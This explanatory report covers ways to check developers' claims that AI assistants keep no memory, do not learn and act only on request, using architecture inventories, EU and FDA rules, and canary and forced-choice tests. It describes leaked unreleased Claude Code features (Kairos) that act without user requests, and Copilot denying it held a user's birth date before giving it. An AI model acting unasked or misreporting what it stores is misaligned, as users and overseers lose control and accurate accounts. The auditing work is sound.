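# Checking developers' claims that an AI system has no memory, does not learn and does not act on its own

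## The three assurances and the parts of a system they concern

A deployed AI system, such as a chat assistant or an agent that handles email, consists of a trained language model and a good deal of ordinary software around it. Developers often give assurances that such a system keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, does not learn from its users, or acts only when asked. People who depend on these assurances usually cannot inspect the developer's servers to see whether they are true, so they must either trust the developer or find a way to check from outside.

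Recent examples appear on developers' own pages. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announced an "Incognito" mode for the company's assistant with the words "Your conversations are not saved". Oxford University Press tells students that the study assistant in its online courses "does not automatically learn or train itself". Waxell's *Platform Assistant* page describes an assistant that answers questions about a customer's software runs, costs and errors. It gives the assurance about action in the words "Everything is initiated by you."

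All three assurances need careful reading. Course instructors at Oxford University Press can see logs of every student's prompts and the replies, so a tool that does not learn can still keep records. Waxell's assistant posts "proactive" findings as notifications that users did not ask for but may ignore. Meta processes Incognito conversations in a secure environment that it says even its own staff cannot access, but TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) found that questions about verification remained.

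A session is one continuous exchange with a system, after which, according to the developer, nothing carries over. Retention means keeping any information from a session after it ends, whether or not the model can later use it, so the instructors' logs count as retention. An unprompted action is a message or other action that no user request led to, such as a proactive notification.

Hospitals have relied on the no-learning assurance for years. In 2019 only two AI products had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and were in clinical use, one for diabetic eye disease and one for signs of stroke. Zagoudis (2019) reported that both were "locked", meaning that only the manufacturer could modify the algorithm, whereas an "adaptive" algorithm learns from new data in use. The rules now make it easier for manufacturers to change their products. The FDA's *Marketing Submission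 Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer sets out future modifications. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then update the software without a new application for each covered change. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) classified a type of radiology software that comes with such a plan. A hospital told that a system does not learn therefore also has to ask whether and how the manufacturer may change it.

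Schools care most about what a breach would expose. Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare* (2025) describes a breach at PowerSchool, a widely used student information system, and reports that the teaching site Khan Academy deletes chats after 365 days. Skolon, which supplies digital tools to schools, makes a much stronger promise about its assistant. Lovell writes in *The white picket fence* that "the trail ends the moment you close the tab", and presents this as a way to satisfy the GDPR, the European data-protection law. The GDPR limits how long an organisation may keep personal data, so a wrong statement about retention also concerns the privacy regulators who enforce it.

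Businesses that buy AI systems pass developers' assurances on to their own customers. Lesson (2026) wrote to Microsoft's support forum on behalf of a platform that processes property appraisals. The platform needed prompts not to be logged or retained beyond in-memory processing, partly because of commitments to its own customers. A company that gives an agent access to its mailboxes or payment systems likewise depends on the assurance that the agent acts only on request.

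### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a teacher asks an assistant to draft a letter to the parents of a pupil who has missed three weeks of homework. The request goes first to server software, which assembles the text the model will process. The text starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, followed by the conversation so far and the teacher's new message. All of this has to fit in the context window, the span of text the model can process at once.

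The software may also add text from a retrieval index or product memory. A retrieval index is a searchable store of documents. Oxford University Press's assistant uses one. It converts the student's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning, and matches it against a textbook converted the same way. Product memory is a store of notes from a user's earlier sessions. If the teacher's assistant has one, the software might insert a note that this teacher likes short letters.

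The model runs only now. Its weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it turns input into output. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the letter is complete. The computation also produces intermediate results for every token, known as the key-value cache. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes these results as transient, but a provider can keep them for a time after the request ends, as a prompt cache, so that a later request with the same opening runs faster.

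The output may also be something other than a letter. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how the surrounding software can treat the model's output as a call to a tool, for example to query a database, and feed the result into the next prompt. Another tool might send the letter. The servers may also write logs. Microsoft, which hosts models for business customers on its Azure cloud, runs an abuse-monitoring system that may select a sample of a customer's prompts and outputs for review, and the company keeps a separate data store for human reviewers. Some products also have a scheduler, which can start the whole sequence automatically, for example every Monday at seven or whenever a new homework record arrives.

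| Part | What can outlast the session | Assurance it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything, until the developer changes them | No learning |
| Context window | Nothing, unless the product saves the conversation | No memory |
| System prompt | The developer's text, and any user details the product writes into it | No memory |
| Prompt cache | Intermediate computations, for a period the provider sets | No memory |
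| Logs | Prompts and replies, for a period that policy sets | No memory; no learning, if they feed later training |
| Product memory | Notes about the user | No memory |
| Retrieval index | Documents, including any the user uploaded | No memory |
| Tools | Files, records and messages they create | No memory; no unprompted action |
| Scheduler | Pending tasks and their triggers | No unprompted action |

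### Frozen weights in a product with memory

Researchers use the word "memory" for several of these parts. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work that treats the weights as long-term memory and the key-value cache as short-term memory. Lin's division is more useful for checking an assurance. It has three layers: parametric memory in the weights, contextual memory in the current input, and external memory in the logs, profiles and indices outside the model. Lin uses "stateless" to mean only that the weights stay fixed during ordinary use.

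Microsoft, for example, states in the documentation for its Azure service that "the models are stateless" and that no prompts or outputs stay in the model. The same document lists optional features that store message history, as well as files that customers upload and the data store for abuse monitoring. These statements are compatible because the first is about the model and the others are about the service around it, but a buyer who read only the first would misunderstand the product.

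Anthropic's assistant Claude is a consumer example. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude adds topics to a set of short files during a chat, and the user can read, edit or delete each file. If the user mentions a new project deadline today, the next conversation can draw on it. This does not require a weight update (a change to the weights after deployment), because text from the files can enter the context window.

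The opposite confusion arises within a single session, when a system seems to learn from what a user tells it. If a user corrects the spelling of a colleague's name, every later reply has it right because the correction is part of the text that the model processes each time. According to CloudBees' *How the AI Assistant works*, the assistant for the company's software platform has access to the history of the current session, and refreshing the page starts a new session without it.

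Keeping weights fixed during use is a design choice, however. Zhoubian and colleagues survey test-time training methods, including Titans, that change some of a model's parameters while it is in use. For a product built this way, an outsider would have to ask whether those changes are discarded when the session ends. A product can also learn from its users without any weights changing during a session, if the developer collects logs for months, trains on them and releases a new version. A new version counts as a weight update even if no user data went into it.

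### Cannot, does not and will not

Assurances also differ in strength. "The system cannot do this" means the capability is absent. "It does not" describes a current setting or policy, and "it will not" is a promise about future behavior. Developers often switch between these wordings.

According to *Safety & good practices*, by the debt-collection company InDebted, the power to change anything is "a capability it doesn't have" when the company's assistant is in read-only mode, rather than a limit it has instructions to respect. This holds only in that mode, and the user can switch to another in which the assistant edits notes and resolves claims. The research organisation LawZero wants to go much further. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio sets out the research goal of an AI that is non-agentic, "memoryless and state-less". LawZero acknowledges that its formal safety case rests on assumptions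 and does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor, which may have abilities that the predictor lacks.

Customers can sometimes check on screen that a system does not do something. Azure customers with approval to turn off storage for abuse monitoring can look for an attribute named ContentLogging, which appears with the value "false" only when that storage is off. This is better evidence than a statement alone, but the value comes from Microsoft's own system and can change later.

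When a developer says a system "will not" do something, the exceptions matter as much as the promise. Proton says that its assistant Lumo never keeps users' data or trains on it, except where a user gives express permission with anonymised feedback. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells access to Anthropic's models, describes a zero-retention policy with exceptions for legal requirements and malicious use. But prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 must be kept for 30 days, and DigitalOcean handles the routing automatically. A customer could therefore move from zero retention to 30 days just by choosing a different model.

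Most assurances about current products are of the "does not" kind, because memory and scheduled action have become normal features. Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It* dates persistent memory for all Claude users to March 2026. On August 25 Anthropic extended the same memory to Cowork, its product for delegating tasks, and TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) noted that users could not keep it on in chat while blocking Cowork from using it. Memory is on by default for individual plans. On Team and Enterprise plans it is off by default, and each user can turn it on only if the administrator allows it. Whether Claude has memory therefore depends on the plan and its settings, so an auditor who tests a company account learns little about a personal one.

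Scheduled tasks spread over a similar period. Ouyang (2026), in *How I Built a Shared AI Second Brain for My Scheduled Tasks*, dates their arrival in ChatGPT to January 2025 and in Cowork to February 2026, with recurring cloud tasks in Perplexity's agent by July. Tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can start on a schedule, when another program sends a request, or when something changes in a code repository. A user still requested each such task, though perhaps months earlier. It is harder to say that Microsoft's Scout acts only when asked. CXM's *Microsoft's New Always-On 'Scout' AI Agent Works While You're on Calls* (2026) reports that Scout runs continuously in the background, monitoring calendars and flagging stalled decisions, whereas Microsoft's Copilot responds to prompts. A buyer who needs a system without such features has to confirm that they are off, and find out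 which accounts that covers and who can turn them on.

### Kinds of evidence and two statistical ideas

An outsider can use four kinds of evidence. Architecture disclosure is the developer's account of how the system works, ideally including a state inventory that lists every component that can store information or start an action. A black-box test uses only the inputs and outputs available to an ordinary user. For example, the tester might plant a unique random item, called a canary, in one session and look for it in later ones. Remote attestation is a hardware-signed report of which software a distant machine is running. Audit access lets an examiner inspect code, settings and records inside the company.

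Black-box tests produce counts, and counts need some statistics. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing but chance were at work. Suppose a tester draws a random code from 00 to 99, mentions it in one session, and asks for it in a fresh session. If nothing carries over, the answer will match one time in a hundred. This holds even if the model favours certain numbers, because the tester's draw is random. The tester does this ten times with a new code each time and gets two matches. The chance of two or more matches by luck is

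1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.004,

so the p-value is about 0.004, and luck is a poor explanation. It does not follow that the assurance has a 0.4% chance of being true, since the calculation assumed from the start that nothing carried over. Repetition matters too. A tester who runs 20 independent tests on an honest system, and counts any p-value below 0.05 as a finding, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

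More commonly, the trials produce no matches, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound on the true rate. Let r be the true probability that a trial produces a match. The probability of n independent trials without a match is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the largest rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence. For small r the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Thirty trials without a match give a bound of about 10%, 300 give 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. The bound never reaches zero, and on a service with a million sessions a day, a rate just under 1% would still affect almost 10,000 sessions daily.

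The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the use that matters. Three hundred sessions from one account on one afternoon fail this condition if the product writes its memory overnight, or if the feature is on only for other kinds of account. The rate r also measures only hits, and retention that never reaches the model's output produces none, so a developer could log all 300 sessions in full and the tester would still count 300 clean trials.

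## Stating the claim precisely and getting the architecture disclosed

Trials that find no violation support an assurance only if some trial could have contradicted it, and most assurances on product pages are too vague for that. An invented example is a homework assistant for secondary schools. Its maker, a small company, rents the language model from a larger company, the model host, and runs everything else on its own servers. Pupils sign in with a school account and type questions into a web page, and teachers can upload worksheets. On its website, the maker promises that the assistant "remembers nothing, never learns from pupils and speaks only when spoken to".

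Before it buys an AI assistant, a school can settle four things for each claim: the system boundary (which machines and companies the claim covers), the time window, the exceptions, and the observation that would prove the claim false. Otherwise, if the school later found a pupil's essay in a server log, the maker could reply that the log, not the assistant, had kept it. If the assistant sent reminders at weekends, the maker could say that every pupil had agreed to them by signing up.

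The boundary can be the same for all three phrases. A sensible boundary includes the maker's servers, the model host, the page running in the pupil's browser, and every other supplier that receives pupils' text. Those other suppliers are easy to overlook. For example, many web products send crash reports to an outside error-tracking service, and these reports may contain whatever the user had just typed. The school's network and a screenshot on a pupil's phone are outside the boundary because the maker does not control them.

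The maker has to list every exception. If it reserves the right to keep data "where necessary to operate the service", nothing anyone finds could refute its claim, because the maker decides what is necessary.

### "Remembers nothing"

The maker could replace this phrase with a statement that, starting one hour after a session ends, nothing a pupil typed or uploaded in it affects the assistant's output in any later session, for that pupil or anyone else. A session ends when the pupil closes the page or sends nothing for 30 minutes.

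In symbols, let x be everything the pupil enters in the earlier session, x′ any other text the pupil might have entered instead, y the input to the later session, and o a possible output of that later session. The system has no memory if

P(o | x, y) = P(o | x′, y) for all x, x′, y and o.

In words, the probability of each later output is the same whatever the pupil typed before. Computer scientists call this condition non-interference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982 for systems in which one group of users' actions must not affect what another group sees.

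The condition compares probabilities because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose a pupil mentions a dog called Biscuit on Monday and asks for a story about a pet on Tuesday. If the name Biscuit appears in 2% of such stories after the conversation about the dog, but in 0.1% after a Monday conversation about cats, the system has memory, even though almost all the stories would show no sign of it.

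The definition of an output also matters. A prompt cache changes how soon a reply arrives, but not its words. If response time counts as an output, a system with a prompt cache breaks the condition until the cache empties. The hour in the maker's wording allows time for that.

No retention is a stronger condition than no memory. Let s(x) be everything that the machines inside the boundary hold once the hour is up, if the pupil typed x. No retention means that s(x) = s(x′) for all x and x′, so someone who read every disk could not tell what the pupil had typed. A later output depends only on this stored state, the new input and chance. If the stored states are equal, the probabilities of later outputs are equal too, so a system without retention has no memory. A system without memory can still retain data, because a log that no other program reads changes s(x) but never changes an output.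 Even a billing record of how much text each session used would violate no retention.

The school therefore needs a separate statement about retention, and that one needs exceptions. The maker might list three:

- an abuse log, which keeps flagged messages for 30 days;
- backups, which keep copies of that log for another 35 days;
- legal holds, meaning orders to preserve records for a court case or an investigation, which last until the court or authority lifts them.

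The retention periods have to be added together, because a message that enters the log today leaves it on day 30, but a backup made that morning is kept until day 65. A school that read only the first line would tell parents that messages are kept for 30 days, less than half the true period. A single record outside the list, or one older than its limit, would refute the statement.

### "Never learns from pupils"

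On a narrow reading, this phrase means that the weights do not change:

W(t) = W(0) for every time t from the release of a version until its announced replacement,

where W(t) is the full set of weights in use at time t and W(0) is the set at release. The equality is exact. A change to one number among billions breaks it, and anyone who holds both sets of files can detect the change by comparing their cryptographic fingerprints.

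The maker also has to say which weights it means. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes adapter layers, trainable modules that fit a language model to a particular task without altering its core parameters. A maker could train a new adapter on pupils' questions every night and still truthfully say that the model's own weights had never changed. W therefore has to include any adapters, the embedding model behind the textbook index, and any trained filter that screens messages.

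Many parents would care more about a different promise, that no text from pupils, and nothing derived from it, will be used to train any version, now or later. Neither promise implies the other. If the model host quietly updates the model using licensed textbooks, it breaks only the first promise. If the maker saves pupils' questions from this year to train next year's announced version, it breaks only the second.

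The maker cannot make either promise on its own, because the model host controls the main weights. The maker needs a contract with the host that names a fixed model version and bars the host from training on the traffic. Finding two different fingerprints under one version number would then show that the first promise was broken, and finding pupils' text in a training record would show that the second was broken.

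### "Speaks only when spoken to"

Let A be the set of everything the system sends or does, and R the set of users' requests. The assurance holds if

for every a in A there is an r in R such that r → a,

where the arrow means that the request came first and led to the action. This can be too easy to satisfy. If "led to" covers any link at all, a pupil's original sign-up leads to every later message, and the assurance can never fail. A stricter version requires that the request named the action or its kind, that the person had the authority to make it, and that it was still in force. A teacher who asks for a quiz reminder every Friday until the end of term has then requested the Friday reminders, but not a message on Tuesday that praises a pupil's progress.

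Some exceptions are desirable. If a pupil writes about self-harm, a school may well want the software to alert a member of staff, even though the pupil hasn't asked it to. The maker should disclose this alert. It should also count every message sent under the assistant's name as the assistant's, including any from the maker's marketing software, because a pupil can't tell which program sent it.

A single message with no matching request refutes the claim that a system does not act on its own. The claim that it has no memory is harder to refute, because doing so usually requires comparing many sessions.

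### The state inventory

With precise statements and a state inventory, the school knows what to look for and where. Lin criticises policies that skip the inventory. The American Psychological Association, for example, warns authors that the organisation behind an AI tool will likely have access to what they enter. Lin objects that this treats separate data stores as a single risk, and suggests asking where the data is stored, who can access each layer, and what rules govern its retention and reuse in training.

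For the homework assistant, a completed inventory might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Component | What it can store or start | For how long | Who can switch it on | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page in the browser | Unsent drafts | Until the pupil closes the page | Maker | The page's code, which any user can open |
| Session store | The conversation so far | 30 minutes after the last message | Always on | Server code, data-flow diagram |
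| Weights, including adapters | Whatever training put into them | Until the next version | Model host; maker for adapters | Contract, fingerprints of the files |
| Prompt cache | Intermediate computations | Up to one hour | Model host | Host's documentation and settings |
| Abuse log | Flagged messages and replies | 30 days | Always on | Privacy policy, log settings |
| Backups | Copies of the abuse log | 35 days | Always on | Backup schedule |
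| Error reports | Text from just before a crash | 90 days | Maker | List of suppliers, code that builds the report |
| Worksheet index | Teachers' uploads | Until a teacher deletes them | Teacher | List of indexed files |
| Product memory (off) | Notes about each pupil | No limit | Maker, by a server setting | Server code, value of the setting |
| Scheduler | Friday quiz reminders | Until the end of term | Teacher | List of pending tasks |
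| Safeguarding alert | A message to school staff | No storage of its own | School | Alert rules, record of sent alerts |

The table shows that the maker's retention statement is false, because error reports hold pupils' text for 90 days and are not among the statement's three exceptions. The worksheet index raises a smaller problem. The statement covers only what pupils type or upload, so if a teacher uploads marked essays, the index can keep pupils' words permanently without contradicting the statement.

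The product memory is off, but the maker has built it and can turn it on without asking anyone. The maker can therefore say that the assistant does not keep notes about pupils, but not that it is unable to keep them.

The hardest part of an inventory is knowing whether it is complete. The school can ask the maker to follow one request through the system and list every place where the text is stored and everything that can make each component run. For agents, published descriptions of typical designs help. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) divides the software around the model in eleven coding agents into seven subsystems: the main loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, orchestration (starting and coordinating sub-agents), and extensibility. An examiner can check that the inventory has an entry for each. Extensibility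 needs particular attention because a plugin that a user installs later can add a store or a trigger missing from the maker's list.

### What each form of disclosure leaves out

A marketing page gives the assurance and little else. It rarely names the boundary or the exceptions, and the maker can rewrite it overnight.

A privacy policy is more informative about retention. It usually lists the kinds of data, the purposes and sometimes the retention periods, and a regulator may hold the company to it. But it often covers all of a company's products, and because it deals with personal data, it need not mention a weight update based on other material or a scheduler that sends reminders.

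A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, test results and safeguards at release. The school using the homework assistant could read the card for the host's model and still learn nothing about the maker's logs. Publishing the weights has the same limitation. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek's official app adds filters on its servers that interrupt or overwrite replies on politically sensitive subjects, and someone with only the weights would not find them.

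A data-flow diagram shows which components exchange data, so it is the closest of these documents to a state inventory. A typical diagram omits how long each component keeps data and what triggers the component to run. It also reflects what an engineer believed when drawing it, and may miss components added later, such as an error-tracking service.

Source code can answer questions that the other documents leave open. Barbaste and colleagues found very different memory designs among coding agents. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of roughly 100 lines, keeps one running list of messages, while OpenAI's Codex CLI has a pipeline that maintains the agent's memory across sessions. Reading code can also show that something is absent, which a finite number of outside tests cannot do. In about four million lines of code, Barbaste and colleagues found no agent that uses embeddings to search code. An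 examiner could use the same method to confirm that a program contains no product memory.

However, such findings quickly go out of date. The researchers had examined eight of the systems one quarter earlier, and three of their observations from that edition needed substantial revision. Source code also does not show the settings on the developer's servers, what the logs contain, or what staff do by hand.

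Published code does not prove which software the developer ships. A reproducible build provides that proof, because anyone can compile the source and compare the result with the shipped program. This is enough for software on the user's own machine. For software on a remote server, the user also needs evidence that the server is running that program, which is why Apple combines published software with remote attestation in its cloud service for AI requests.

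### Unannounced functions in Claude Code

An accident in March 2026 showed how much source code can add to a public description. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that a routine update of Claude Code included an internal debugging file, which pointed to an archive of the full source, nearly 2,000 files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

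The code contained dozens of feature flags (switches that turn functions on or off) for features that looked complete but had not shipped. One let Claude review its latest session and carry lessons over to other conversations. Another enabled a "persistent assistant" that kept working in the background while the user was idle. A state inventory would need a row for each.

Programmers who read the leaked code described two background features. According to *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), a function named autoDream waits for five sessions and 24 hours of inactivity, then starts a background agent that reviews and consolidates Claude's memory files. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* describes Kairos, a background mode that Anthropic had not announced. Every few seconds, Kairos receives a prompt asking whether anything is worth doing, and either acts or stays quiet.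 It can fix errors, respond to messages and update files without a request from the user.

These are outsiders' readings of unfinished code. *Inside Claude Code* treats autoDream as part of Kairos, while *Claude Code Source Leak* describes the two separately.

The leak shows that a company can build memory and background action into a product well before it describes them to the public. It did not prove any assurance false, because the features were not live. By August 2026, Anthropic's public documentation included a page titled "How Claude remembers your project", which is cited in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

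The code was also useful for planning tests because it showed what triggers each feature. A tester who ran three sessions in one afternoon would never trigger a function that waits for five sessions and a day of inactivity. The type of flag also affects how a feature can be turned on. *Inside Claude Code* reports that several flags compile to "false" in the published build, so those features could not run until users installed a new build. By contrast, a maker can change a flag on its own server at any time, without users installing anything.

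The half a million lines of Claude Code's source cover only the part of the system that runs on the user's machine. The source cannot show what Anthropic's servers log, how long they hold a prompt cache, or which weights they use.

### What EU law asks developers to write down

A school usually cannot make a company hand over its source code, but the EU's AI Act will oblige some makers to document part of what an inventory needs. The Act's definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy" and says that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (*Article 3*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Recital 12*, in the European Commission's text, explains adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use, and autonomy as some independence from human involvement.

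These terms do not match the three assurances. A developer that trains its next model on users' questions could argue that its system does not change while in use. Product memory is a borderline case, because it changes how the system responds without changing any weights. Autonomy is a matter of degree, so the term does not distinguish an assistant that waits for requests from one that acts without them.

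The documentation duties apply only to high-risk systems. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. A homework assistant that only explains fractions is probably not covered, but one that also marks answers and uses the marks to choose the next exercise probably is, because the list includes evaluations that steer a pupil's learning. A provider may argue that its system is exempt because it poses no significant risk. The amending regulation (Council of the European Union, 2026) confirms that the provider must document that assessment before launch, and adds that national authorities should be able to request it.

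None of this applies to a homework assistant yet. The National Law Review reports that the amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for high-risk uses in education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Osborne Clarke's text gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

From those dates, the provider of a high-risk system must have a technical file. According to the European Commission's text of *Annex IV*, the file describes how the software components "build on or feed into each other", which versions are in use, which changes the provider has planned in advance, and which relevant changes it has made over the system's lifetime. This would help fill the first column of the inventory. But the annex does not require the provider to state how long each component keeps users' data or what can make it act.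 The file is also meant for authorities, which have their own inspection powers, and for certifying bodies, so a school that wants to see it should say so in the contract.

The Act permits learning after release, with conditions. If a high-risk system continues to learn, the European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires its provider to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If the homework assistant marked essays too harshly and then learned from its own marks, it could become harsher each term.

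A major change to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's text of *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. But under Article 43, which SpringLex reproduces, changes through learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical file. A system can therefore keep its legal approval while its weights change. Because a valid approval is not evidence that W(t) = W(0), the school has to read the list of planned changes.

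The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so their developers cannot claim without qualification that they have "no memory". The maker of a high-risk homework assistant, for example, would have to list event logs as an exception to that claim and say whether they contain pupils' words.

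### Locked and changing algorithms under US rules

For AI in general, Lin points to the Generative AI Profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which calls for documentation of fine-tuning, retrieval and monitoring after deployment. The profile is voluntary, but the FDA has binding powers over medical devices, and its rules deal directly with learning.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA called an algorithm locked if it gives the same result every time for the same input and does not change with use. A language model can meet the second condition without the first, because a model with fixed weights may still answer the same question in different words. A hospital that wants to know whether a product learns should therefore ask whether its weights change, since a developer could use "locked" to mean either condition.

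Under the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, manufacturers should describe the planned modifications, provide a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan must make clear whether changes are made automatically or manually, and whether every device receives the same change or each site gets its own.

When a supplier tells a hospital that its stroke software does not learn, the hospital can use the plan as a list of exceptions to that claim. If the plan allows retraining on new scans, the hospital can ask for notice and a new version number each time the software is retrained. It can also ask whether its own patients' scans are in the training data, since a statement that the weights are fixed would not cover this.

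## Testing from outside for memory across sessions

A school can test the precise "remembers nothing" statement without the maker's help by planting canaries and checking for them after the hour specified in the statement has passed. The result can mislead because the system may produce a canary by chance, or may have a memory that the tester's questions don't reveal.

### Planting canaries and looking for them

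The steps go in this order:

1. Draw the canaries at random from a long list, and draw a control string from the same list to go with each. Record both sets before the test starts, and never type the controls into the system.
2. Plant one canary per session during an ordinary task. A pupil who wants help with a thank-you letter might mention a guinea pig whose name comes from a list of 1,000.
3. End the session as the maker defines it and wait out the stated hour. Leave some canaries for a day and others for a week.
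4. Open a new session in the same account on the same device. Begin with tasks in which the canary could come up naturally, such as a story about a pet, and ask about it directly only afterwards.
5. Repeat this from the same account on another device, from another account on the same device, and from another account on another device. Use separate canaries for each, because a reply that contains a canary puts it into a second session.
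6. Ask the same questions in an account that never received any canary. Have a program count exact matches with canaries and with controls.

If each story names one guinea pig, the right name would appear by chance less than once in 300 trials on average. Nine right names and no control names would be strong evidence of memory. Where a canary turns up also narrows down which part of the system carried it.

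| Canary reappears in | Likely carrier |
|---|---|
| Same account, same device only | Storage in the browser |
| Same account on any device | Product memory or saved history on a server |
| Another account, same device | Browser storage, or a link the maker draws between accounts on one device |
| Another account, another device | A store that users share, such as the retrieval index, or a weight update |

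A canary can also reveal that a developer trained on users' text, but usually only once a new version is out, so this test needs its own schedule.

A tester who plants only random codes as canaries would underestimate how much a system that stores summaries of conversations remembers about people. Many products store summaries rather than full conversations, and a summary often drops a meaningless code. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, from a pattern with about 5.6 billion possibilities, so a chance match was practically impossible. When the researchers switched an agent built on Google's Gemma 3 12B from storing full messages to storing key facts, the share of canaries they could recover fell from 73% to 29%, while the agent's success at questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%.

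Invented personal facts avoid this problem. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) made up two people with 83 personal facts each, ranging from diet to immigration status, and gave the facts rare but plausible values. In June and July 2026 they used these people to test ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in about 3,800 sessions. They automated an ordinary web browser because the programming interfaces (APIs) of these products don't include long-term memory. The school likewise has to test the page that pupils use, because a clean result from the model host's API would not rule out a memory that the maker has added.

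The tester does not need to ask the system to remember anything. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users and found that 96% arose without an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found the same for 95% of 7,051 memory updates. Still, some canaries should include a cue, such as the word "remember". When Jarin and colleagues pasted in text that happened to contain such words, the share of facts that Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%.

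Running the whole procedure on a product advertised as having memory also helps. If the canaries don't reappear there either, the questions are too weak to detect memory, and a negative result on the homework assistant is little evidence that it has none.

### Asking the system what it remembers

Asking the assistant whether it remembers the pupil gives only weak evidence. The model has access only to its context window, not to the servers, and a stored fact gets into that window only if the surrounding software looks it up. If the software fetches nothing, the model may well reply "I don't have any memory of you" even when data about the pupil is stored. A developer can also write a standard answer into the system prompt. A "yes" is no more reliable, since a model can guess a plausible detail and present it as a memory.

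In tests by Jarin and colleagues, Copilot denied having the user's birth date when asked directly, then gave it in reply to a differently worded prompt. The researchers had already deleted the chat history, and a full birth date is very hard to guess, so the date must have come from some other store.

General questions also recover fewer facts than specific ones. "What do you remember about me?" drew 26 of the 83 facts from ChatGPT, while questions that named each fact in turn drew about 59. The pages where users can view their stored memories were also incomplete. In the runs without a "remember" cue, Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the facts on these pages, although questions recovered 34% of them from Gemini and 40% from Copilot. OpenAI acknowledges in its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details.

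Jarin and colleagues report no control account that had never received the facts, so these percentages may include correct guesses. Some facts, such as gender or marital status, have so few possible values that a model could guess them. The rare values make guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the results, but a control account would have shown how often the model guessed correctly.

### A forced choice between two strings

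A forced choice can detect influence from an earlier session that is too weak for the planted text to appear in a reply. The tester takes two strings from the same list, plants one at random and ends the session. In a new session, the tester shows the system both strings in random order and asks it to pick one, for instance as the name of a pet in a story. A system without memory therefore picks the planted string half the time, even if it strongly prefers some names or always takes the first option.

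Suppose the tester does this 400 times. If the system has no memory, the number of correct picks X follows a binomial distribution with

mean = 400 × 0.5 = 200, standard deviation = √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10.

The probability of 217 or more correct picks is then about 0.0495, and the probability of 216 or more is about 0.061. So 217 is the lowest count at which a tester can reject chance at the 5% level.

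Now suppose that the true hit rate is 60%. The mean becomes 240 and the standard deviation √(400 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 9.8. The threshold of 217 lies about 2.4 standard deviations below this mean, so

P(X ≥ 217) ≈ 0.99.

The test would miss such a system about once in a hundred attempts.

A 60% hit rate indicates poor memory. If the system recalls the string in a fraction m of trials and guesses in the rest, its hit rate is m + (1 − m)/2, which equals 60% when m is 20%. If it recalls the string in only 10% of trials, its hit rate is 55%, and a test with 400 trials would detect the memory only about 64% of the time. Detecting it 99% of the time takes about 1,600 trials.

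A score of exactly 200 does not rule out memory either. At 95% confidence, the hit rate could still be as high as 54%, which corresponds to recall in about 8% of trials. A careful tester also asks open questions, which are better at finding memory that is rare but complete. If none of 400 open questions produces a match, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.75% on the rate of full recall, at the same confidence level.

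A score far below 200 would also count against the assurance, because a system with no memory has no way to avoid the planted strings. Such a score could occur if the software has instructions not to mention what it has stored. To test for both high and low scores at the 5% level, the tester rejects chance as the explanation if there are 221 or more correct picks, or 179 or fewer.

The calculation depends on using each pair of strings only once, because each question puts both strings into a new session. The trials should also cover many accounts, because trials within one account are not independent. The tester should decide beforehand how to score refusals. Tossing a coin for each one keeps the baseline at 50%.

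### What a null result leaves open

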